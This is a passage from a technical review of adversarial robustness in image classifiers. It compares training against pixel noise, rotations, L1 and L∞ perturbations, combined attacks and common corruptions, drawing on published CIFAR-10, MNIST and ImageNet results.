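When no network scores best on every measure, the designer must choose a compromise. A network is Pareto optimal if no other network does better on one measure without doing worse on another, and the Pareto front is the set of all such networks. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) presents a training method that approximates this front. The method minimises a weighted sum of four losses, for unperturbed images, pixel noise, rotation-translation attacks and flow attacks, which displace individual pixels slightly.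 For each batch of images, it chooses the weights by solving a small optimisation problem that keeps the weighted losses close together. A setting r controls the overall weight on robustness.

Including flow attacks changes the picture of "spatial" robustness. The table shows scores on CIFAR-10, each an average over several attack strengths.

| Training (score, %) | Pixel noise | Flow | Rotation-translation |
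|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| Pixel noise | 70.2 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| Flow and rotation-translation together | 12.1 | 83.6 | 41.0 |
| All losses, worst for each image | 52.0 | 85.3 | 40.1 |
| All losses, equal weights | 49.7 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| All losses, Pareto weights | 51.7 | 80.4 | 66.4 |

Training against pixel noise greatly improves robustness to flow attacks but reduces robustness to rotations, so it conflicts with only some of the attacks that move pixels. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST and on Caltech-256, a dataset of larger photographs. They explain it with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the answer. Networks trained on pixel noise or flow attacks respond mainly to the outlines of objects, while networks trained on rotations respond to pixels spread across the picture. This fits the idea that defences against pixel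 noise and rotations use different features, but it doesn't show that a network could not use both.

The rotation scores call for caution because Sun and colleagues search for rotations by following gradients. Engstrom and colleagues found this method unreliable because the loss has many misleading local peaks. Sun and colleagues argue that adding flow perturbations smooths out these peaks, but their undefended network still scores 57.3%, while the undefended network of Engstrom and colleagues scored under 3% against an exhaustive search. The budgets differ and the 57.3% includes weak attacks, but it is clearly not a worst-case figure.

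The Pareto weights improve on equal weights by at most two points in the table, but they help more when one attack is much stronger than the others. With a pixel-noise budget of 16/255 in training, equal weights gave 56.4% accuracy on unperturbed images and 51.4% against rotations. Pareto weights at r = 4.0 raised these to 71.7% and 59.7% and lowered the pixel-noise score by 0.8 points. The Pareto front describes networks trained with particular methods, so a better method or a larger network could move it.

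### Equivariant layers without adversarial training

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that building symmetry into a network can increase its robustness to pixel noise. They replaced parts of standard convolutional networks with layers equivariant to rotation or scale and used no adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, under a projected gradient descent attack with ε∞ = 0.01, a standard network had 2.5% accuracy. Adding a rotation-equivariant branch raised this to 24.7%, and adding a scale-equivariant branch as well raised it to 29.6%.

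In their experiments, a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network whose convolutions were all equivariant to quarter turns kept 52.4% accuracy at ε∞ = 0.03, almost as much as the 54.0% of a standard network with adversarial training. At ε∞ = 0.05, the equivariant network kept 37.8% and the standard network 42.1%.

These results don't contradict the theorem of Tramèr and Boneh, which limits the average of two robust accuracies on an artificial distribution. Wang, Uddin and colleagues measured accuracy under pixel noise but not under rotation or translation attacks. Equivariance to quarter turns also doesn't guarantee robustness to the rotations in the usual attack, which are at most 30 degrees. The results don't contradict the experiments of Kamath and colleagues either, who measured how a network changes as it trains on wider ranges of rotation. An equivariant network could start out more robust to noise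 than a standard one and still lose that robustness during such training.

The theory in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* doesn't explain a gain of this size. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the gradient of an equivariant network is the same size at an image and at its rotated copies. Robustness to noise depends on how large the gradient is, and the proof doesn't imply that it is small. The paper also argues that equivariance reduces sensitivity in directions that correspond to rotation. But with quarter turns, each image has only four rotated versions, all far apart, so no small change to the image corresponds to one of these rotations.

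The attacks are also too limited to establish the gain. The paper uses a one-step attack and projected gradient descent, but does not give the number or size of the projected gradient descent steps. It reports no results from a gradient-free attack, which could reveal gradient masking, or from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Kamath and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an undefended VGG16 to almost zero at a similar budget with only ten steps. Equivariant layers might explain the difference, but so might a weak attack or misleading gradients. The equivariant network kept 12.5% accuracy at ε∞ = 0.10, where the attacker can change every pixel value by a tenth of its full range. That is surprisingly high for a network that never trained on attacked images.

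The ranking of the architectures is also unstable. The network with both rotation and scale branches was the most robust on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but on a version of the dataset with blur, fog and other corruptions, it averaged 3.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, compared with 7.3% for the standard network and 13.6% for the one with only a rotation branch. Networks that applied the equivariant layers one after another lost almost all their accuracy under projected gradient descent at larger budgets. If symmetry itself protected against noise, the benefit should depend less on how the layers connect and whether the images are corrupted. A gradient-free attack on the fully equivariant network would show whether it is robust to noise at all, and an exhaustive search over rotations would show whether it gives up robustness to rotation in exchange.

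## Attacks that combine perturbation types

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who can choose any one perturbation type for each image but can't combine types. A real attacker could rotate a picture slightly and then add noise. A model that resists noise and rotation separately may still fail against the two together, so high union accuracy can overstate how safe a joint model is.

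### The affine attack

Tramèr and Boneh define an attacker who divides one budget between two perturbation types. For each input, the attacker picks a fraction β between 0 and 1 and applies

r = r₁ + r₂, with r₁ in β·S₁ and r₂ in (1 − β)·S₂

where β·S₁ is the first perturbation set with its budget multiplied by β. On CIFAR-10 with ε∞ = 4/255 and ε1 = 7.8, an attacker who chooses β = ½ may shift every value by 2/255 and also spend an L1 budget of 3.9 on a few values. For rotations and translations, β scales the largest angle and shift, or the number of positions in the artificial model.

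Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack. Setting β to 0 or 1 gives an attack of a single type, so the affine attacker can do everything the union attacker can. Accuracy under the affine attack is therefore never higher than union accuracy.

For two norm balls, the affine attacker's perturbation set is their convex hull. At the budgets above, the hull contains every L2 perturbation of size up to √(ε1·ε∞) = 0.35, while the union of the two balls contains every L2 perturbation only up to about 0.14. A network that withstands the affine attack on an image is therefore robust to all L2 perturbations of that image up to size 0.35, even if its decision boundary is curved.

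### Why mixing two norms gains nothing against a linear model

Since L∞ noise can move a linear classifier's total w·x + b by at most ε∞‖w‖₁, and L1 noise by at most ε1‖w‖∞, an affine attacker can move it by at most

β·ε∞‖w‖₁ + (1 − β)·ε1‖w‖∞

An affine attack's effect on a linear classifier's score is a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it can't exceed the larger one. For example, with weights (3, 1, 1, 1), ε∞ = 1 and ε1 = 2.5, L∞ noise can change the score by 6 and L1 noise by 7.5. An equal split changes it by 6.75, so the attacker does better to use only L1 noise. Splitting never beats the stronger single attack for any input or any two norms, so a linear classifier's accuracy under the affine attack equals its union accuracy on any data distribution.

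This argument only requires the network to be linear on the convex hull of the two balls around each image. A ReLU network meets this condition when, for each image, one of its linear regions contains both balls. With more than two classes, the argument applies to the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score. Real networks are at best approximately linear over such distances, so for them the result is a prediction to test.

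### A classifier that resists either norm but not a mixture

Tramèr and Boneh show that the prediction can fail badly for a non-linear classifier. They return to the distribution with one strong coordinate x₀ and d weak ones, with α = 2 and p₀ = 97.7%, and set the budgets at

ε∞ = 3/√d = 1.5η and ε1 = 3

The L∞ budget is a quarter below the 2η that made L∞ and L1 noise mutually exclusive. The classifier is

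f(x) = sign( 3·sign(x₀) + (2/√d)·(x₁ + … + x_d) )

Measured in the direction of the correct label, the weak part of this sum has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The strong part is 3 when x₀ has the correct sign and −3 when it does not. With d = 10,000, the attacks affect an input whose x₀ starts out correct as follows:

1. The L∞ attacker lowers every weak coordinate by 0.03, which lowers the weak part by 6. The sign of x₀ doesn't change, so the answer stays correct if the weak part was originally above 3.
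2. The L1 attacker reverses the sign of x₀ at a cost of just over 1 and spends the rest on weak coordinates, which lowers the weak part by only 0.04. The answer stays correct if the weak part was originally above 3.04.
3. An input that meets the second condition also meets the first. The weak part exceeds 3.04 with probability 68.4%, and x₀ starts out correct 97.7% of the time, so union accuracy is about 66.9%.

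The weight of 3 works because the two attacks affect the weak coordinates differently. After the L∞ attack, the weak part averages 2 in the wrong direction, and a correct strong coordinate can outweigh it. After the L1 attack, the weak part averages nearly 4 in the right direction and can outweigh a reversed strong coordinate.

The classifier must use the sign of x₀. If it used 3x₀ instead, an L1 attacker could push x₀ from 1 to −2, which would lower the sum by 9 and leave about 16% accuracy.

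Tramèr and Boneh put the union accuracy at 65% or more for every d of at least 200. Their calculation assumes the L1 attacker uses 2 units of its budget to reverse x₀, although just over 1 is enough to change its sign. If the attacker uses only that much on x₀, union accuracy is about 62.5% at d = 200, still clearly better than chance, and reaches 65% only from about d = 740.

No classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, which is chance, against the affine attack at the same budgets. The attacker uses two thirds of the L∞ budget, which equals η, to subtract the mean from every weak coordinate, and one third of the L1 budget, which equals 1, to move x₀ to zero. The input then has the same distribution for both labels, so it contains no information about the correct one.

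This also explains why the classifier has to be non-linear. A linear classifier has the same accuracy under both attacks, so at these budgets its union accuracy can't exceed 50% either.

More generally, erasing the weak coordinates takes a share η/ε∞ of the L∞ budget, and erasing the strong one takes a share 1/ε1 of the L1 budget. The affine attacker can do both whenever

η/ε∞ + 1/ε1 ≤ 1

The budgets in the counterexample meet this condition exactly. A slightly smaller budget of either type would leave some information in the input.

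Joint robustness can therefore exist at budgets just below the impossibility threshold, though achieving it may still greatly reduce accuracy. At these budgets, the earlier total variation bound for the L∞ and L1 attacks limits average robust accuracy to 69.1%, while each specialist keeps more than 97% against its own type. The example also shows that a jointly robust classifier may not be robust to combined perturbations, because its union accuracy can depend on the attacker using only one type at a time.

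### Why noise and movement reinforce each other

Combining noise with a rotation or translation is stronger than either attack alone, even against linear models. In the artificial version, a rotation or translation swaps x₀ with the coordinate at one of N positions. For any linear classifier that gives x₀ the largest weight and every other coordinate a smaller positive weight, Tramèr and Boneh construct an input that withstands each attack separately but not the combination. Let E = ε∞‖w‖₁ be the most that L∞ noise can lower the classifier's weighted sum.

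1. Choose an input with label +1 and a total of 1.1E.
2. Arrange its values so that the most harmful swap is with the nearest position and lowers the total by exactly E.
3. Noise alone leaves a total of at least 0.1E, and so does any swap alone. Both single-type attacks fail.
4. The affine attacker makes the nearest swap, which needs a budget of only 2 positions out of N, and spends the remaining share, 1 − 2/N, on noise. The total becomes 1.1E − E − (1 − 2/N)E = −(0.9 − 2/N)E.

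This is negative for any N above 2. With 49 positions, the attacker gives up about 4% of the noise budget and gets the full effect of the most harmful move.

Against a linear model, the damage from noise is proportional to the budget used, so splitting the budget between two norms does no more damage than using it all on the more damaging one. The damage from a rotation or translation isn't proportional to its size, and a small one may be the most harmful. Inputs close to the constructed one fail in the same way, so the combined attack strictly lowers accuracy on this distribution, though the proof doesn't establish by how much.

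### The measurements of 2019

Tramèr and Boneh tested affine attacks on joint models they trained on the more damaging of two attacks for each image. To combine L∞ with L1 noise, they updated the two perturbations in turn. To combine noise with movement, they drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, ran an L∞ attack on each transformed image with the remaining budget, and kept the most damaging result.

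| Dataset and perturbation types | Union accuracy (%) | Accuracy under affine attack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation-translation | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation-translation | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |

They left out combinations of norms on MNIST because gradient masking made those results unreliable.

The ranking fits the theory, since mixing noise with movement did far more damage than mixing two norms. Tramèr and Boneh go further and conclude that combinations of norms are no stronger than their union. The drop of 3.1 points doesn't quite support that, because it amounts to 31 of the 1,000 test images, and a model that was truly linear around the data would lose none.

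The two attacks probably ran on the same images, in which case at least 31 images withstood both separate attacks but failed under the mixture. Either the network is noticeably curved within the hull, or the separate attacks missed some harmful perturbations that the extra search found. Longer single-type attacks on those images would help show which explanation is right. If the two attacks instead ran on separate samples of 1,000 images, sampling error could explain the difference, because the 95% margin would be about 4.3 points.

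Combining norms added little on this network. The mixed attack succeeded on about 5% of the images that had survived the separate attacks, whereas combining noise and movement succeeded on 15% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on MNIST. Still, the 3.1-point drop in accuracy isn't negligible, since the same joint model's union accuracy was only 5.1 points below the no-tradeoff reference.

### Full budgets for both types

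The finding that mixed norms add little also depends on requiring the attacker to split one budget between them. An attacker with the full budget for each norm could move a linear classifier's total by ε∞‖w‖₁ + ε1‖w‖∞, up to twice as much as the stronger attack alone. On the artificial distribution, budgets of η and 1, each half of what the exclusion theorem requires, would then be enough to erase all information about the label.

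Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, argue that splitting the budget between perturbation types limits the attacker unreasonably. A rotated picture looks the same to a person with or without faint noise, so they see no reason to allow less noise when the picture is rotated. Their attacker can apply any allowed rotation and translation, then add any L∞ noise within the full budget. Engstrom and colleagues also tested noise on top of rotations and translations, and found that the combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

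Rowe and colleagues prove that no linear classifier beats 50% accuracy against this composed attack on the artificial distribution, with ε∞ = 2η and a strong coordinate that can reach an eighth of all positions. The proof narrows down the best possible weights:

- Positions that x₀ can't reach get no weight, because noise reverses their contribution.
- Every reachable position needs some weight, or the attacker can hide x₀ where the classifier ignores it.
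- The weights on reachable positions must be equal, or the attacker can move x₀ to the position with the smallest weight.

The reversed evidence then outweighs x₀ in a classifier with equal weights. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the 1,250 reachable positions together contribute about −25 on average, while x₀ contributes at most 1.

The theorem does not settle whether a non-linear classifier could do better. For the version with a noisy x₀, however, Tramèr and Boneh's earlier theorem about the union attacker implies that every classifier performs close to chance when x₀ can reach many positions, because the composed attacker can do everything the union attacker can.

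Rowe and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with five versions of TRADES. They tested each version with an L∞ budget of 0.031 and the usual limits on rotations and shifts. The table gives the results for the highest weight they put on robustness.

| Training (robust accuracy, %) | L∞ | Rotation-translation | Union | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
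| Rotation-translation only | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Worse of the two for each image | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Composed attacks only | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Random choice of L∞, movement or composed | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

The model trained on the worse of the two attacks does well on union accuracy and comes within 2.3 points of the L∞ specialist and 4.6 points of the rotation-translation specialist, but its accuracy falls from 49.9% to 14.3% when the attacker combines the two. This is much larger than the 9.7-point drop in 2019, partly because the noise budget was about twice as large and the attacker didn't have to split it.

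A drop in accuracy under composed attacks isn't by itself evidence of a tradeoff, because the attacker has a larger set of perturbations to choose from. In the last row, choosing at random among the three kinds of attack during training raised composed accuracy by 21 points and lowered union accuracy by less than one. The architecture was the same, so much of the union-trained model's weakness to composed attacks came from its training.

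On CIFAR-10, training only on composed attacks gave worse results than training on the random mixture, even against composed attacks. On MNIST, it did slightly or clearly better than the mixture at two of the three robustness weights that Rowe and colleagues tried, so mixing is not always better.

All the composed scores may be too high, because the attack picks the most damaging of 300 rotations and shifts before adding noise, and adds noise only to that picture. It misses cases where a different rotation or shift becomes more harmful once noise is present.

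### Longer chains of changes

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, later combined changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, with L∞ noise as an optional sixth. They apply the changes in sequence, each with its own full range, so the order matters. Their attack searches for a harmful order as well as harmful settings. To choose the order, it blends the possible changes at each step, adjusts the blend to raise the loss, and then converts the blend into a single sequence.

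On CIFAR-10, searching for the order of the changes instead of choosing it at random reduced an L∞-trained network's accuracy against all six changes from 10.8% to 3.7%. When the attack left out noise and used only the other five changes, the L∞-trained network's accuracy was 21.3%, compared with 44.2% for an undefended network. L∞ training thus reduced robustness to another kind of attack, as it had for the rotation-translation attack on MNIST.

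Hsiung and colleagues then fine-tuned an L∞-robust network on these chains. Its accuracy rose to 66.6% against the five non-noise changes and 21.8% against all six. On ImageNet, a network trained in this way had 51.0% accuracy against hue changes alone and 38.9% against all five non-noise changes. Adding L∞ noise reduced this to 11.8%, a drop more than twice as large as the one from adding the other four changes to hue. These scores may be too high, because the attack searches for rotations by following gradients, which is unreliable.

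Defences can rank differently under combined attacks. Among the top ten CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for L∞ robustness, Hsiung and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.36 and 0.38 between AutoAttack and their composite attacks. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023) widens the search by letting the number of changes vary.

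*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduces an attack that recolours a whole image by applying one function to every pixel's colour. Combining this with other attacks made them stronger without increasing the perceptual difference from the original, as measured by LPIPS, a neural-network estimate of how different two images look. This is some evidence that combined attacks do not succeed only by altering the image more visibly.

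More recent work often gives each perturbation its own physical range instead of dividing a shared budget. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests systems that estimate position and orientation from images. It widens the limits on rotation and contrast together. The narrowest limits are 2 degrees of rotation and contrast factors of 0.9 to 1.1, and the widest are 30 degrees and factors of 0.4 to 2.5.

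Defences can also treat each change separately before combining them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains one model to change the contrast of images and another to change their brightness, then applies one after the other to produce training images. Classifiers trained on these images were nearly 25% more robust to the two changes together than the baselines. However, these changes are learned natural variations, so the result is little evidence of robustness to worst-case noise.

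Guarantees for combined changes are still weak. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies a classifier that averages its answers over randomly transformed copies of an image. It certified 46% accuracy for brightness changes combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels, but only 6% for contrast, brightness and shifts of up to 15 pixels together. The 6% figure may come from a loose proof as well as from the classifier's own errors.

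## The measured cost of training one network against several perturbation types

Networks trained against several perturbation types often score lower against a single type than networks trained only on that type. Tramèr and Boneh measured this shortfall on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2019. They used the same architectures and budgets for both kinds of network, so any difference in scores comes mostly from the attacks used in training.

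### The experiments of 2019

The MNIST experiments used the small convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 experiments used the same group's wide residual network, trained for 80,000 steps on batches of 128 images. The CIFAR-10 budgets were ε∞ = 4/255, about half the usual value, and ε1 = 2000/255, about two thirds of the usual value.

Two strategies for training a joint model are "max" and "avg". The "max" strategy runs every attack on each image and trains only on the perturbed version with the highest loss, which is meant to give high union accuracy. The "avg" strategy trains on the perturbed versions from all the attacks, which is meant to give high average robust accuracy. Both run every attack at every step, so training time grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

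For L1 noise, they designed an attack called SLIDE, which moves the pixel values with the largest gradients by the same amount at each step and skips any that have reached 0 or 1. When the attack always changed the same share of values, the network overfitted to it and did not become robust to L1 noise in general, so they drew the share at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20%.

Each network was tested on 1,000 images, and an image counted as robust only if every attack of the relevant type failed. For L1 noise on CIFAR-10, the attacks were SLIDE with 100 steps and 20 restarts, a slower optimisation attack, and an attack that doesn't use gradients. SLIDE and the optimisation attack gave results within two points of each other on every network, and the gradient-free attack was much weaker, so there is no sign of gradient masking.

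| CIFAR-10 training (accuracy, %) | Unperturbed | L∞ | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ specialist | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 43.7 | 16.4 |
| L1 specialist | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 59.8 | 53.1 |
| Joint, "avg" strategy | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| Joint, "max" strategy | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 61.1 |

The better joint model scores 5.3 points below the L∞ specialist and 3.7 points below the L1 specialist, each measured on the specialist's own perturbation type. Its accuracy on unperturbed images lies between theirs, so joint training reduced robustness here but not accuracy on unperturbed images. With 1,000 test images, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The 3.7-point gap alone is therefore weak evidence, but joint models also lost accuracy on both perturbation types in the two experiments with rotations.

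The "max" strategy did better than "avg" even on average robust accuracy, which "avg" is designed to maximise. The difference of 1.6 points is within sampling error, but it is a third of the shortfall, so the choice of training method could matter. Both joint models reached 100% accuracy in training. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models may rely more on memorisation because they fail to find features that are robust to both kinds of noise.

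### Testing the reference values

Tramèr and Boneh also trained joint models against L∞ noise and the rotation-translation attack. The table compares all three "max" models with the no-tradeoff references and gives the union accuracy we would expect if the specialists' failures were statistically independent.

| Accuracy, % | CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation | MNIST, L∞ and rotation |
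|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each on its own type | 71.0 and 66.2 | 71.0 and 82.5 | 91.4 and 94.6 |
| Joint model on each type | 65.7 and 62.5 | 69.6 and 75.2 | 89.6 and 85.6 |
| Average, reference | 68.6 | 76.8 | 93.0 |
| Average, joint model | 64.1 | 72.4 | 87.6 |
| Union, reference with full overlap | 66.2 | 71.0 | 91.4 |
| Union, independent failures | 47.0 | 58.6 | 86.5 |
| Union, joint model | 61.1 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

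A joint model that matched both specialists on CIFAR-10 would have a union accuracy of 66.2% if the specialists' failures overlapped as much as possible, but only 0.710 × 0.662 = 47.0% if those failures were independent. The actual joint model's union accuracy is 61.1%, which falls between these figures, so we can't tell from it whether the model is less accurate than the specialist on either perturbation type.

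Some evidence suggests a large overlap. The L1 specialist withstands L∞ noise on 53.4% of images and both types on 53.1%, so almost every image that survives L∞ noise also survives L1 noise. The joint model shows the same pattern. Tramèr and Boneh infer that some images are easy to classify robustly whatever the perturbation. However, these figures describe the failures of a single network, while the reference concerns the overlap between two specialists. Counting the images that both specialists classify correctly, each under the attack type it was trained against, would give a less arbitrary reference.

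The joint models fall short by 4.5, 4.4 and 5.4 points in average robust accuracy, which doesn't depend on the overlap. The MNIST model's union accuracy is also 2.7 points lower than independent failures would give, although this difference is within sampling error.

When trained jointly against L∞ noise and rotations, the "max" models lose 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 on MNIST against rotations, but less than 2 against L∞ noise. The "avg" strategy spreads the loss more evenly on CIFAR-10, with 3.2 points against L∞ noise and 4.3 against rotations, and its average accuracy is slightly better at 73.0%. How the loss is divided between the two types therefore depends partly on how the joint model is trained. These losses are modest compared with those from joint training against L∞, L1 and L2 noise on MNIST, where union accuracy was only 52.4%, partly because of gradient masking.

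### Specialists on unfamiliar perturbations

The L∞ specialist's accuracy against L1 noise is only 16.4%, a much larger shortfall than any of these, but it reflects a lack of transfer rather than an effect of joint training. Compared with this specialist, the joint model gains 46 points against L1 noise and loses only 5 against L∞ noise. Many results that researchers cite as evidence of a tradeoff are also failures to transfer.

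One example is the MNIST experiment that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared the L∞-trained network with their own classifier, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"). ABS learns a separate generative model of each digit, searches each model for the image that best matches the input, and chooses the digit whose model explains the input best. It uses no adversarial training. A second version, Binary ABS, rounds every pixel to black or white first and also slightly adjusts each digit's score.

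| MNIST model (accuracy, %) | L∞, budget 0.3 | L2, budget 1.5 | At most 12 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| L∞-trained network | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| ABS | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| Binary ABS | 77 | 39 | 82 |

L∞ training improved L2 robustness but made the network more vulnerable to attacks that change only a few pixels. The median number of pixels an attacker had to change fell from nine for the undefended network to four after L∞ training, so the training removed existing robustness rather than just failing to transfer.

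The two versions of ABS show a tradeoff more directly, because rounding is almost the only difference between them. Rounding raises L∞ accuracy by 69 points and lowers L2 accuracy by 41 points. It cancels any change smaller than 0.5 to a black or white pixel, so L∞ noise of 0.3 usually has no effect. But a change of 0.5 now has the same effect as a full change from black to white. An L2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can therefore flip nine pixels, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5. Without rounding, the same nine flips would require an L2 norm of 3.

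The size of the change in L∞ accuracy also depends on the budget. Plain ABS withstands L∞ perturbations of up to 0.23 on half the images, nearly three times the median for the undefended network, but accuracy at a budget of 0.3 reflects little of this improvement. The 0.3 budget also favours the L∞-trained network over Binary ABS. Schott and colleagues found that Binary ABS would be far ahead at 0.35.

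ABS might look more robust than it is because attackers can't easily compute its gradients. Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack specifically for ABS, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The model also scales poorly. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 had only 54% accuracy on unperturbed images.

### Transfer across budgets on ImageNet

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, scored networks over six budgets for each attack. Their score is

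UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against that attack)

The denominator uses whichever specialist does best at each budget. A score of 100 therefore means a network matches the combined performance of a set of specialists, each chosen for its budget. Even the best L∞ specialist scores only 89.1 against L∞ noise, because no single network is best at every budget.

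Kang and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on the 100-class subset of ImageNet used in their earlier study. They tested eight attacks: L∞, L2 and L1 noise, elastic deformations, changes to the JPEG encoding, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Budgets are on a 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Training (UAR) | L∞ | L2 | Mean of the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
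| Ordinary | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2400 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| Joint, L∞ budget 8 and L2 budget 2400 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

L∞ training up to a budget of 4 improves robustness to every attack in the table. Increasing the budget from 8 to 16 raises the L∞ score by 6.5 points but lowers the L2 score by 12 and the mean of the other six scores by almost 5. Whether L∞ training helps or harms robustness to other attacks therefore depends on the size of the budget, as expected under the view that the budgets cause the trade-off.

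L2 training transfers better, even to attacks that don't resemble L2 noise. The joint model in the last row performs nearly the same as the L2 specialist. It scores 2.6 points below the matching L∞ specialist and 1.2 below the L2 specialist. These losses are small, but adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the computation for almost no benefit.

### Joint training that hurts both types

Kang and colleagues obtained much worse results when they combined L∞ with L1 noise. They used the "max" strategy and doubled both budgets from one row of their results table to the next.

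| Budgets (L∞, L1) | L∞ specialist, L∞ score | L1 specialist, L∞ and L1 scores | Joint model, L∞ and L1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 76,500 | 59.8 | 50 and 70 | 48 and 66 |
| 4, 153,000 | 72.1 | 54 and 81 | 51 and 72 |
| 8, 306,000 | 82.6 | 59 and 87 | 44 and 62 |

The L1 specialist beats the joint model on both perturbation types at all three budgets, although it never trained on L∞ noise. The same architecture, trained on the same images, can therefore be more robust to both types than the joint model is, so an inherent conflict in the data can't explain the joint model's shortfall relative to the L1 specialist.

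At the largest budgets, the joint model averages 53, about 32 points below the reference of 84.8. The L1 specialist averages 73, so at least 20 of those points must be lost because of how the joint model was trained. The other 12 could have any cause. Comparing the joint model only with the two specialists' separate best scores would have attributed all 32 points to a tradeoff.

Joint training against L∞ noise and elastic deformations gave erratic results. The L∞ score fell from 68 to 35 when both budgets doubled, then rose to 69 when they doubled again, while the elastic score went from 63 to 65 to 43. At the smallest budgets, the joint model scored only 4 to 5 points below each specialist. Unstable training is a better explanation for the L∞ collapse than a conflict in the data, which would be unlikely to make the score collapse at the middle budgets and recover at the largest.

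### Blur, fog and other corruptions

Blur, fog and camera noise can also degrade images without any attacker. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 such corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Robustness to attacks carries over to some of these corruptions.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the connection for random noise. Suppose a classifier's boundary is flat near an image, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value causes an error with probability μ. The nearest error is then at an L2 distance of

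d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used for the Gaussian classes. On a CIFAR-10 image, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, while a typical noisy image is 5.5 away. Moving the boundary further from the image helps against both attacks and random noise. Several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to this relation.

Adversarial training accordingly improved accuracy on noise and blur in the same experiments, but lowered it on fog and reduced contrast. At the most severe contrast reduction, an undefended CIFAR-10 network had 85.7% accuracy, while the L∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 55.3%.

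Some of the harm comes from training with too large a budget. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained 18-layer networks at different L∞ budgets. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with ordinary training, 73.8% at the usual budget of 8/255, and 82.7% at 1/255. They attribute the difference to accuracy on uncorrupted images, which falls at larger budgets and lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. Even at the best budget, L2 training reduced accuracy on fog and contrast. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, the average gain was less than one point.

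Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation based on frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies represent fine detail. Random noise has much more of its energy at high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on gradual changes, which makes it more robust to noise but less robust to fog.

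When noise was restricted to the lowest frequencies, the undefended network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network made fewer errors. Placing a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast, much as adversarial training does. The filter experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the frequencies directly and involves no attacks.

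Frequency explains only part of the trade-off. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on real fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. The noise matched the strength of each frequency in fog but not the way the waves line up to form a pattern, which evidently also affects robustness.

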